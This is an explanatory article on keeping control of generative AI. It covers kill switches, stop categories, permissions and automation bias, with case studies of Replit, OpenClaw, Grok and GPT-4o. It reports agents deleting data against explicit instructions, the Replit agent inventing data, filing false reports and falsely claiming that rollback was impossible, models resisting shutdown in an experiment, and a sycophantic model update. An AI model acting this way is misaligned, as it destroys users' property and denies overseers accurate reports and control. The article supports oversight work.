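# Keeping control of generative AI: kill switches, overrides and over-reliance

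## What controlling a generative AI system involves

Generative AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini produce text, images, computer code or actions in response to instructions. Keeping control of such a system requires the technical ability to configure, correct and stop it. It also requires users to keep their own judgement, because a stop button is of little use if they no longer notice when to press it.

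### The system and the people around it

A generative AI system combines a model with a program, instructions and tools. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a company adjusts by training on text and other data. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. By itself, the model only produces output. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) gives the example of a model asked to send an email. The model produces a request, and the email is sent only when a program with access to the account carries out that request. The program is ordinary software, so someone can revoke its password or close its account whatever the model produces.

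An agent is a generative AI system that takes actions through tools, often many in a row without a person approving each one. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed thirty widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. To qualify, a product had to make at least three tool calls on its own, change things on a computer and work from a loosely worded goal. The index grades autonomy by the user's remaining role, from operator, who directs the work, through collaborator, consultant and approver, to observer, who watches. One product can cover most of that range, so a person using a familiar chat window may not realise that the next request will set off purchases or file changes.

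Several parties share control of a generative AI system. The developer trains the model and usually runs the servers that host it. The deployer, a business or a person, puts the system to use in its own work. Users type the requests, and governments can order the others to act where the law allows it. These shares of control overlap. OpenAI controls both the model and the surrounding software in ChatGPT Agent. HubSpot, a maker of business software, builds its Breeze agents on OpenAI's models and leaves much of the configuration to its customers. As Staufer and colleagues point out, neither HubSpot nor the customer fully controls or sees what the other has contributed.

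Divided control matters when something goes wrong. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm and kept 1,213 for analysis. Roughly eighty percent of those had no stop. Where someone could have stopped the system but nobody did, the missing element was mostly legal authority in cases of deepfakes, fraud and similar harms, and mostly the technical means in cases involving agents and physical machines.

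### Configuration, supervision and intervention

Control before use means configuring the system. During training, the developer shapes the model's general behaviour, partly to achieve corrigibility, which means that the system accepts correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it. The developer or deployer then writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's messages. Finally, software outside the model enforces permissions, which limit what an agent can reach or do.

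A database account that lacks the right to delete customer records is a stronger safeguard than a system prompt that forbids deleting them, though the two can look equivalent on a checklist. The missing right blocks the deletion whatever the model outputs, while the prompt only influences that output. Perez cites an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which most models became more likely to resist shutdown when the instruction to allow it was moved from the user's message to the system prompt. Perez concludes that stopping an agent has to depend on controls it cannot alter, disable or get around.

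Supervision means that someone monitors the system while it is running, or approves particular steps before they take effect. Of the thirty agents, three that work through a command line asked for explicit confirmation before sensitive steps such as editing files or running commands, and four browser agents did so only for high-risk steps such as logging in and paying. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice that the user had reached a limit. Lawyers use the term "human oversight" for arrangements that let people monitor an AI system and intervene in it, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems.

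People intervene when they object to what the system has done or is about to do. An override is a person's decision to reject, change or reverse what the system has recommended or done. A pause suspends activity and a shutdown ends it, but neither repairs damage already done. Rollback can repair some of it by returning a model, its settings or the data it changed to an earlier version. This requires a saved copy of that version, such as a backup of a deleted table, and it cannot undo some actions, such as sending a letter.

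Stop controls are common but far from universal. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. Four others (Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n) ran autonomously with no documented stop, and on some business platforms the only options were to halt every agent at once or withdraw the deployment. The survey relied on public documents and ran no tests, so an agent with no documented stop control may still have one. A stop button can also do too little. *AgentStripes* (2026), a scheme for grading how mature an agent is, counts an emergency stop only if halting "actually stops the ongoing work".

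### The emergency stop in industry

A kill switch, in the broad sense now usual in AI policy, is any mechanism made to stop an AI system, or cut off what it needs to act, quickly and reliably. The image comes from the factory floor, where engineers have long distinguished between ways of stopping a machine. The standard for the electrical equipment of machinery, IEC 60204-1, has three stop categories, which the equipment maker Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* summarises:

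- Category 0 cuts the power to the moving parts at once. The stop is uncontrolled.
- Category 1 keeps the power on while the machine comes to a controlled stop, then cuts it.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

Only categories 0 and 1 qualify as emergency stops under a companion standard, ISO 13850. According to iTeh's *Safety of machinery*, a summary of that standard, the stop command must also stay in effect until someone resets it by hand where it was triggered, and the reset may permit a restart but must not cause one. *Stop Category*, a glossary by the manufacturer wenglor, explains that category 2 is for changes of operating mode. Engineers treat the emergency stop as a backup. Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems* describes it as a "complementary protective measure" for use when other ways of reducing the risk have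 failed.

Whether to cut power at once or slow down first depends on the safe state, a condition in which a stopped system, and whatever depends on it, does no further harm. For an escalator, the safe state is standing still. A chemical plant is harder to stop safely because the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material in check. Perez describes how an abrupt halt there can cause the release that the operators wanted to prevent, which is why trained staff and automatic systems shut the plant down in a fixed order.

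Agents resemble the plant more often than the escalator. Suppose an agent is moving customer records between two databases. Killing the program immediately, the equivalent of a category 0 stop, may leave some records in both databases and others in neither. A category 1 stop would let the agent complete or reverse the current transfer, then revoke its access. A category 2 stop would pause the agent but leave all its passwords valid, which suits a change of instructions but not an agent suspected of breaking into other machines. Even after a careful halt, someone has to deal with any tasks the agent has already scheduled and any instructions it has sent.

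### Why there is no single plug

A factory machine draws its power from one place that its owner controls, but an AI agent may depend on several systems controlled by different companies. The model may run on the developer's servers and the agent's program on a cloud provider's, while the accounts the agent uses are held with a bank, a mail service and a dozen other companies. Switching off the model prevents new output, but it does not recall a payment or end a script that the agent has already started on somebody else's computer.

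How hard it is to shut off an AI system depends on how far its activity has spread. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall interviewed Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, who considers a local cutoff technically trivial ("You literally unplug a cable") and a global one almost impossible. Vermeer thought local measures could be enough for the incidents seen so far, if defenders know where the system is running.

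There are therefore many partial switches rather than a single one. The clearest scheme for sorting them is in *AI Kill Switches* (November 2026), by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It groups them by intervention level, from the chips and buildings that run a system up to the software and networks through which it acts. Each level has one or more intervention owners, the people with technical control of that switch, who may have no connection to the company that built the AI. The actions available at each level range from narrow to broad. On the network, an owner can block one address or sever the connections between many. In the physical infrastructure, an owner can act on a single chip or an entire data centre.

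*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), names the owners in more detail. Its table lists the measures in order, with the least precise and most costly at the bottom.

| Measure | Who can carry it out | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting and monitoring | Developer, deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
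| Voluntarily cutting connections or revoking credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent has accounts that no person knows of |
| Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines outside the developer's control |
| Shutting down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator refuses, is out of reach or is compromised |
| Forcing network disconnection | Network carriers, internet exchanges, operators of shared data centres | One overlooked route is enough to keep the system online |
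| Cutting grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup generators take over, or the agent uses computers abroad |

Some proposals would build the switch into the hardware. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) suggested operating licences for data-centre chips, which would work only while the manufacturer or a regulator kept renewing a key. Unlike an ordinary kill switch, this would stop the system unless someone acted to keep it running. Companies already sell finer controls. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account.

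Narrow actions do less collateral damage, but they require more knowledge. Feldgoise and colleagues note that to choose one, a decision-maker has to know where the incident originates, what least disruptive measure would end it, who owns that measure, how to reach them and how to check that it worked. A thief using a commercial chatbot calls for blocking an account. An agent that has escaped its test environment without the deployer's knowledge may call for several broad measures at once, taken by owners who have never spoken to each other. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, is one attempt to settle some of these questions in advance.

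### Automation bias and over-reliance

Most of these measures depend on a person noticing that something is wrong and trusting their own perception over the machine's. Psychologists have studied for decades how often people fail to do this. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to miss what the machine misses, despite other available evidence. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA on computer aids in cockpits and similar settings, divides the resulting mistakes into two types. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the aid did not flag it. In an error of commission, a person follows the aid's instruction without checking it or despite contrary evidence.

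Skitka measured both with eighty students at a simplified flight simulator. The students tracked a target, watched gauges and pressed buttons when their aircraft passed certain points. One group also had a monitoring aid, and the experimenters told them that the aid could err but the gauges were always accurate. On six of the hundred events, the aid gave no prompt. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, against 0.18 for students without it. On six other events, the aid gave a wrong instruction that the other instruments contradicted, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times.

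Two other results suggest that the participants were not simply gullible. The aided group gave about 89 correct responses out of 100, against 84 for the unaided group, so using the aid was reasonable. Its members also relied on the aid despite underestimating its accuracy, which they put at around 81 percent when it was 94. They were students doing an artificial task, not pilots, but experience does not seem to eliminate over-reliance. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found complacency among experts as well as novices, mainly when several tasks compete for attention, and found that simple practice does not remove it.

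Over-reliance, the broader term, means accepting AI output more often than its accuracy warrants. Under-reliance is the reverse, as when a doctor ignores a tool that is usually right. Frequent agreement proves neither, because someone who accepts nineteen of twenty answers may be using the system well if the one they reject is the only wrong one. Acceptance is hard to compare with accuracy for language models. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points to their conversational manner, their long textual output and the range of tasks they serve. Unlike a gauge reading, which is either right or wrong, a four-page memo can be soundly argued but contain one wrong figure on which the argument depends.

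### Bainbridge's irony

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how automation affects the person in charge. It describes a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not automate, and must also monitor the machine and take over when it fails. These are the hardest parts of the job, and automation removes the routine work that used to prepare people for them.

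Manual skill fades without use, and so does the ability to recall how the process behaves. An operator who has only been watching also lacks a current picture of the plant. Bainbridge mentions that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone called in by an alarm has no such time. People also cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. If a company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, the human monitor has no adequate basis for deciding which of the computer's decisions to accept, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task".

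Her remedies depend on how difficult and expensive it is to stop the machine. Where shutdown is simple and cheap, the machine should shut itself down. An aircraft cannot shut down in flight, so its crew needs regular simulator practice. The most reliable systems may need the largest investment in training because they give people the least practice. For failures that unfold within seconds, she accepts only a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says nobody should build the process.

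Not all of this applies to generative AI. Bainbridge wrote about refineries and flight decks, and she grants that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure. An editor with an afternoon to check a draft is in a far better position than a plant operator facing an alarm, but someone overseeing an agent that takes hundreds of steps an hour is much closer to the operator's position. Even without time pressure, people lose skills they don't practice, and an editor who stops writing will in time become a worse judge of drafts.

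### Four questions about who is directing whom

There is no standard test for whether a person is using an AI system or is in effect being directed by it, so the four questions below are only a working way to compare cases. The example is a caseworker in a benefits office who prepares decisions with the help of a language model.

1. Who set the goal? If the caseworker decides to refuse an application and asks for a letter explaining why, the decision is hers. If the system selects the applications to refuse and she polishes the letters, it is hers only on paper.
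2. Can the person judge the output? She needs the file, enough knowledge of the rules and enough time to compare the two.
3. Can they refuse it without penalty? A manager who demands a written justification for every disagreement, and none for agreement, has made acceptance the cheaper choice.
4. Could they carry on without it? Suppose the developer withdraws the model tomorrow. The office then depends on whether anyone there still knows how to decide a case.

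The answers are matters of degree, and they can differ from one another. A traveller who relies on a translation app in a foreign hospital cannot judge the output and could hardly manage without it, yet the traveller alone sets the goal. The last question also affects the kill switch, because an organisation that cannot work without a system has a strong reason not to stop it. Vermeer told Hall that organisations have incentives not to use a kill switch even where building one is trivial, because a shutdown disrupts operations and puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

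## Replit and OpenClaw: agents that deleted data against instructions

Jason Lemkin, in July 2025, and Summer Yue, in February 2026, each lost data to an AI agent after plainly telling it to leave their data alone. Neither case involved an attacker, and neither user had the reasons an organisation may have for not pressing a stop button. Lemkin posted about his experiment day by day, and Yue later shared a screenshot of her exchange with the agent, so their accounts show fairly precisely where control broke down.

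### Replit: a freeze that existed only in the chat

Replit is an online service where people build software by describing it to an AI agent, a practice called vibe coding. The agent writes and runs the code, and can publish the result as a working app. Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people who start software companies, was delighted with it at first. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), he wrote on 17 July that three and a half days of building had cost him $607.70 on top of his $25 monthly plan, and that he was "locked in". The next day he complained that the agent was covering up bugs with invented data and reports. He then found that it had deleted his live production database, which held records of 1,206 executives and nearly as many companies.

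It did so during a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system. Engineers usually enforce a freeze by locking the software that releases new code, but Lemkin's consisted of instructions to the agent. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes one of them, "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". He also said he had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding*, published by his company SaaStr, connects those warnings with the freeze. But in The Register's report, the remark follows his complaint about a 4,000-record database of fictional people, so some of the warnings may have concerned invented data.

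The agent could reach the live records because Replit apps then used one database for both testing and real customers. SaaStr concedes that its team never thought to check this. Lemkin had no chance to intervene because the deletion was over by the time he looked. In his first post about it, he wondered whether the agent had deleted the database between sessions.

The agent then stated that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. This was false, and on 19 July Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked. SaaStr says the false statement nearly prevented the recovery and points out that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation. Lemkin could have read the documentation himself, and The Stack noted that the quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered database changes. He relied on the agent for advice on repairing the damage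 it had caused, which is a clear case of over-reliance.

When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and rated the damage at 95 out of 100. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model has no record of its own computation to consult and generates an explanation that fits the conversation. Several news reports nevertheless treated it as a confession. The replies also repeated the directive against further changes, which suggests that the directive was still available to the model and that the agent acted against it.

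Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on 20 July that such a deletion "should never be possible". NDTV reported that he also promised a refund and a postmortem. He announced two main changes: separate databases for development and production, and a planning mode in which the agent can discuss the code but not alter it. Lemkin praised the improvements. He also wrote that day that no vibe-coding app could enforce a freeze, and that Replit's agent had broken his latest freeze seconds after he posted this.

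Replit took far longer to complete the separation than to announce it. According to its *Development and production databases*, the agent now reads live data through a read-only copy and cannot change it. But the company did not shut down the old databases shared between original apps and their copies until 8 June 2026, and it still explains how to check whether an older app uses one database for both development and production.

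### OpenClaw: four messages in three minutes

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through a chat app such as WhatsApp. Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. She had tried the agent on a small test inbox for weeks before using it on her real one. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete but "don't action until I tell you to" (Willison, 2026). The agent started deleting emails without waiting for her approval.

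Yue's screenshot shows her trying to stop the agent from her phone. At 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 she told it to stop and do nothing, and at 6:03 she typed "STOP OPENCLAW". Meanwhile the agent was running commands to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of messages to keep, and to continue until it had cleared everything old. Yue ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she killed all the processes there.

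By then the agent had removed hundreds of emails. Neither Willison nor Windows Central reports how many she got back. The commands in the screenshot moved messages to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them for thirty days, so she could probably restore most of them.

Yue blamed compaction, in which the software around a long-running agent replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary because the model can process only a limited amount of text at once. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she concluded that the summary had left out her instruction. That fits the agent's weeks of good behaviour on a small inbox, but it is her own diagnosis. Another user suspected standing instructions that told the agent to be proactive. Yue replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find beforehand but might have missed one. She called the incident a "rookie mistake"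 and said that the weeks of success had made her overconfident.

A simpler reason why her messages had no effect is that the software seems to have passed them to the model as ordinary conversation. Two days after her post, the Openclaw Newsletter listed a new version of the software. In its release notes, OpenClaw (2026) added "stop openclaw" and the exact phrase "do not do that" to the messages that trigger a stop. The notes do not mention Yue, although one of their examples is "STOP OPENCLAW!!!". The current list, in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, also includes "stop don't do anything", so three of her four messages would now halt the agent.

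The new stop works only if the phrase is the whole message, so "stop deleting my email" probably still goes to the model as an ordinary message. By default, OpenClaw passes such messages to a running agent only after the agent has finished its current round of tool calls. Stopping programs that the agent has started in the background takes a separate command, which the user has to ask the agent to run.

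### Why a permission holds when an instruction fails

The two instructions probably failed in different ways. Lemkin's was still in the conversation and did not prevent the deletion, while Yue's had gone.

The loss is easier to explain. *OpenClaw Memory Masterclass*, a guide by VelvetShark, one of the software's maintainers, describes a context window of 200,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Standing instructions, the conversation and everything the tools return share that space. By default, the software reserves 20,000 tokens and acts 4,000 tokens before it reaches the reserve, when the context hits 176,000 tokens. It prompts the model to save important notes to a file, then summarises the older messages and leaves roughly the last 20,000 tokens unchanged.

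A single large result, such as a long list of emails, can push the conversation past the threshold. The software then compresses the conversation without saving notes first. In either case, it summarizes the oldest text first, including any instruction from the start of the session.

Rules in a file last longer because OpenClaw reloads the file from disk. After the incident, Yue's agent saved a rule there requiring it to show a plan and get approval before acting. VelvetShark recommends saving rules this way but warns that prompts do not enforce anything, and the Replit case supports that warning.

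A permission takes effect later, when ordinary software checks the model's request against a rule. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* sets out five modes for commands on the user's computer:

- "Deny" blocks every command.
- "Allowlist" runs only the commands on a list.
- "Ask" also runs those, and refers any others to a person.
- "Auto" sends the others to an automatic reviewer before it turns to a person.
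- "Full" runs everything without asking.

By default, the software refuses a command that needs approval if it cannot reach anyone to approve it. The list can restrict what a program does as well as which programs run, so Yue could have let the mail program search her inbox and do nothing else. Compaction would not have removed that limit. The agent might still have found another program with access to the same mailbox, so it would be safer to make the agent's access to the mail account itself read-only.

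Such controls protect only people who turn them on. According to OpenClaw's security guide in May 2026, the software ran commands without approval on a machine with one trusted user unless that user chose a stricter setting. The guide described this as an intentional choice for user experience. A new user would therefore have started in the permissive mode, though the guide does not show how Yue had configured her agent in February.

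### Controls to set up before the agent starts

An administrator can prepare for both kinds of failure, and the best first step is a test environment that shares nothing with the live system. If Replit had provided one, Lemkin's agent could have wiped the test data and left his customers' records intact. Live data can still be lost with separate databases, because publishing the app applies changes in the test database's structure to the live one. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for approval, but a user who renames a column and doesn't confirm that it is a rename will lose the column's data. Some users also dislike the extra work. In a forum thread titled *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, one user calls the separation "a little annoying" and asks for the old arrangement back, and another suggests connecting the live app to the test database.

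Least privilege is the principle that an agent should have only the access its task requires. OpenClaw's guide advises users to start with the smallest access that works and widen it as they gain confidence. Its hardened configuration lets the agent handle messages but denies it access to commands, files and automation. Yue did widen access gradually, but her test inbox was smaller than her real one, whose size triggered the compaction. Weeks of success on the test inbox were therefore little evidence of how the agent would behave on the real one. A fair trial has to resemble the real task in any respect that could make the agent fail.

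Access should also expire. SaaStr concluded that agents should access production systems only with explicit, temporary authorisation. If an agent cleans up a database for ten minutes each night, a password that lasts fifteen minutes is enough. After it expires, a forgotten or misbehaving copy of the agent can no longer use it, even if nobody has noticed the problem.

Actions that nobody can undo need separate limits, such as a cap, a delay or a second person's consent. Replit keeps a production database for seven days after a user deletes it, and support staff can restore it during that time. A cap of twenty deletions per confirmation would have reduced Yue's loss from hundreds of emails to twenty. A person's approval should cover only the action they approved. OpenClaw ties each approval to the exact command and, where it can, to the script file involved, and it refuses to run the command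 if the file has changed since the approval.

The surrounding software has to produce the logs, because an agent's report on its own work is model output and can be false. Lemkin's agent had been producing false reports before it deleted anything. OpenClaw saves a transcript of each session on the user's computer, but an agent that can run commands under the same user account could alter or delete it. Keeping a copy on another machine avoids this.

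Backups let Lemkin recover his data, but they are easy to misunderstand. Replit's *Checkpoints and rollbacks* explains that a rollback leaves the database unchanged unless the user selects an extra option, which restores only the development database. The production database needs a separate procedure. Replit's *Data recovery* adds that only certain plans include scheduled backups and that people with read-only access cannot restore anything. An administrator who rehearses a restoration will discover these details before an emergency and will not have to ask the agent whether recovery is possible.

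The last control is a stop, which should end the agent's process and revoke its credentials. Killing the processes on the Mac mini stopped Yue's agent, but the passwords it had used would still have worked for a second copy or a scheduled task. Revoking one password, on the other hand, leaves the process running with whatever other access it has. The stop also has to be within the user's reach. Yue could start work on her inbox from her phone but had to be in the same building to end it. In Lemkin's case, even a perfect stop button would have come too late, because a database can carry out a delete command in moments. Preventing that loss required denying the agent permission to delete the data, and repairing it required a backup.

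### When an abrupt stop leaves a worse mess

Killing everything at once suited Yue's case because the agent moved each email to the trash in a single step, so stopping it between two messages would not leave either one partly deleted. A payment can involve several steps, and stopping an agent between them could leave the payment incomplete.

Suppose an agent is paying forty employees. For each payment, it sends an instruction to the bank, waits for confirmation and marks the employee as paid. An administrator kills the process just after the agent sends the seventeenth instruction. The company's records now show sixteen payments, but the bank may have made seventeen. Restarting the agent from those records may pay the seventeenth employee twice, while assuming that the payment went through may leave that employee unpaid. Killing the process also cannot recall an instruction already sent.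 GoClaw's *Panic Stop*, the manual for another agent's emergency stop, lists network requests already in progress among the stop's limitations.

A controlled stop would first block new payments. The software would then wait for the bank's response on the seventeenth payment, record it, revoke the agent's access to the bank and end the process. The records would match the bank's, with seventeen people paid and twenty-three waiting. Revoking access too early would prevent the software from checking with the bank whether the seventeenth payment had gone through.

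This works only if something outside the agent, such as the bank or the payment software, can block new payments. Otherwise, the administrator can only ask a misbehaving agent to finish neatly, which again relies on the agent following an instruction. If the payments are going to a fraudster and no outside block exists, killing the process is better. It leaves one uncertain payment of €2,500 to investigate, whereas letting the remaining twenty-three go through would cost €57,500.

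Good design makes the choice easier. If every payment carries a unique reference and the bank rejects duplicates, the administrator can kill the agent and restart it without paying anyone twice. Databases offer a similar safeguard called a transaction, a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. An agent that moves each customer's records in a single transaction can stop abruptly without leaving any customer's records split between two systems.

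### Stop functions as products

Companies have begun to sell stop functions for agents. Axios described one from MuleSoft, which makes software that connects business applications. MuleSoft says its product can halt anything from a single request to a whole company account. The switch can cut off traffic that passes through MuleSoft's software, but an agent with its own password to a connected database could still reach it directly. A buyer would also need to measure how quickly a halt takes effect and what keeps running afterwards.

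GoClaw's stop function is simpler. By default, the single word "STOP" triggers it from a web page, Telegram, WhatsApp or a terminal. Users can add other trigger phrases. They can also switch the function off, but the manual advises against this.

In the AI Agent Index, still the best independent count, Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of 30 agents. Yue's experience is a reason to treat that figure as an upper limit on how many of them a user could stop in practice with those controls. OpenClaw already recognised some stop phrases when she was typing hers, since the February release extended an existing list. A survey of features could therefore have credited it with a stop function on the evening she had to run for the computer.

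## Grok and GPT-4o: changing or withdrawing a chatbot in use

Lemkin and Yue each had to control a single agent, whereas a company that runs a popular chatbot can change its behaviour for millions of people at once, often without telling them. It can edit the system prompt, replace the model with a newly trained version, or send some conversations to a different model. These controls let a company correct a fault quickly, but in 2025 xAI and OpenAI each caused a serious failure by using them.

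### Grok: instructions that bypassed review

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly when users of the social network X tag its account in a post. On 14 May 2025 it began inserting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies to unrelated questions. xAI said in a statement reproduced by VentureBeat that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

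xAI admitted that the change had circumvented its review process. It named nobody and, as Heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* pointed out, did not explain how the person had obtained such access. It also gave no end time, though Heise reported that the problem was over after a few hours. The remedy was simple: xAI restored the previous prompt. The Decoder, a news site about AI, recalled that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, that time on a former OpenAI employee. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, reproduces a deleted post, apparently about the February episode, in which xAI's Igor Babuschkin described an employee changing the prompt without asking anyone for confirmation. The review was evidently a procedure that staff could skip, much like Lemkin's code freeze.

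After the May episode, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change. It also promised checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team to watch for bad answers around the clock, but it had a worse failure eight weeks later.

Two changes preceded that failure. Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI deliberately edited the published prompt. One new line told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). Another told it to assume that media viewpoints were biased, according to *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). Then, at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated some of the software around the model, which accidentally added discarded instructions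 to the model's input.

On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the instructions that xAI blamed. They told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and that it should reflect the tone of the post it was answering, reply like a human and keep things engaging. In a thread that already contained hate speech, those instructions led Grok to produce more.

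The discarded instructions were active for sixteen hours before xAI disabled the bot on X. Staff had noticed bad responses that morning, at least three hours before the shutdown at around three in the afternoon. That is slow for a company that had promised round-the-clock monitoring and could stop the replies at any time. Users were still doing part of the monitoring, since xAI's statement that evening credited the millions of users on X with helping it identify problems quickly (Bloomberg Government, *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts*, 2025).

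xAI said it had identified the harmful lines by experiment. But The Wall Street Journal's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* found from the GitHub logs that the company also removed the "politically incorrect" line that night. Both sets of instructions were active during the episode and xAI withdrew both within hours, so the timing does not show how much each contributed.

Publishing the prompts had not worked as a safeguard either. Willison found that the line about offending people had never appeared in the published versions. He called xAI's manual publishing process inadequate and suggested that the public copy update automatically when a new prompt goes live. An automatic copy would still miss text that other software adds afterwards. Reviewers and testers need to see the complete instructions as the model receives them.

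xAI did better with a smaller problem a week later. Its new model, Grok 4, searched the web when users asked for its surname, and found the "MechaHitler" meme. When they asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's announcement that it had changed the prompts and shared the details on GitHub. The prompt collection was still public in May 2026, as SourcePulse's *grok-prompts* shows, although a public file cannot prove that Grok is running on the same text. In July 2026 xAI changed a default setting in Grok Build, its coding tool, which had been retaining many users' data. Willison suspected that it then published the tool's entire code to regain trust.

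None of these promises restricts what xAI's management may decide. The New York Times put the same questions to Grok under successive prompts, as summarised by The Decoder. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the political right on more than half of them, mainly those about government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination, so the prompt had only partial control over the model. Internal review does not protect against a change that the owner wants. Users can object to such a change only if they know about it, so accurate publication matters more than it would if rogue employees were the only concern.

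### GPT-4o in April 2025: an update that passed its tests

OpenAI's failure began with an update to the model itself. GPT-4o had been the default in ChatGPT since May 2024, and OpenAI updated its personality several times. The update released on 24 and 25 April 2025 made the model sycophantic. As well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

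OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of its two post-mortems, explains how this happened. During reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, the company's scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a score based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which users sometimes use to reward agreement. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery. The shorter post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company gave too much weight to short-term feedback.

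The update generally scored well on fixed sets of questions covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality. It also did well in A/B tests, in which OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. But no test in the launch process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's guidelines for model behaviour discourage it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, so they were unlikely to detect that a model was too agreeable to ordinary users.

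Some of OpenAI's expert testers came closer to catching the problem, reporting that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The numbers were favourable, however, and the company launched the update because users in the trial had liked it. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

According to a harsher account in The New York Times, summarised by The Decoder, the update won the A/B tests because people came back to it more often, and the team responsible for the model's tone explicitly warned that it was too sycophantic. OpenAI maintains that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The two accounts disagree about how clear the warning was, but in both, managers gave more weight to a measure of what users liked than to the judgement of people whose job was to assess the model.

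OpenAI fixed the problem in two steps. It watched the early results over the weekend and concluded by Sunday, 27 April, that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began returning ChatGPT to the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI had to keep the service stable. The prompt change came about two days after the update had reached everyone, and the rollback was complete about four days after.

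### What a rollback requires

Changing the system prompt was quicker because it changed only text. The newly trained weights stayed in place, so the prompt could only counteract the model's tendency to flatter. Removing the cause meant restoring the old weights, which required software that still worked with them and gradually moving millions of conversations. OpenAI could do this because the previous version had been in public use until a few days earlier. If the company had discarded that version, the prompt would have been its only quick remedy.

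However, the previous version had not been proven safe. The Decoder reports that it dated from March and had sycophancy problems of its own. In the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) write that company leaders were already receiving puzzling emails that month from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so the March version had not been tested for it either. A rollback also restores the old version's faults, so a company should run any new test on the version it would return to as well as on the one it wants to release.

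Grok's July failure shows that an old version can also be a hazard. xAI had stopped using its old instructions but left them in code that a later update could activate. Old versions belong in an archive, where they can affect users only if someone deliberately restores them.

OpenAI promised to change how it approves updates. It would now block a launch over behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B tests looked good and the only evidence against the update was people's impressions. Volunteers would try some updates first. OpenAI would also announce small changes and list their known limitations. It had not done so in April because it expected the effect to be subtle.

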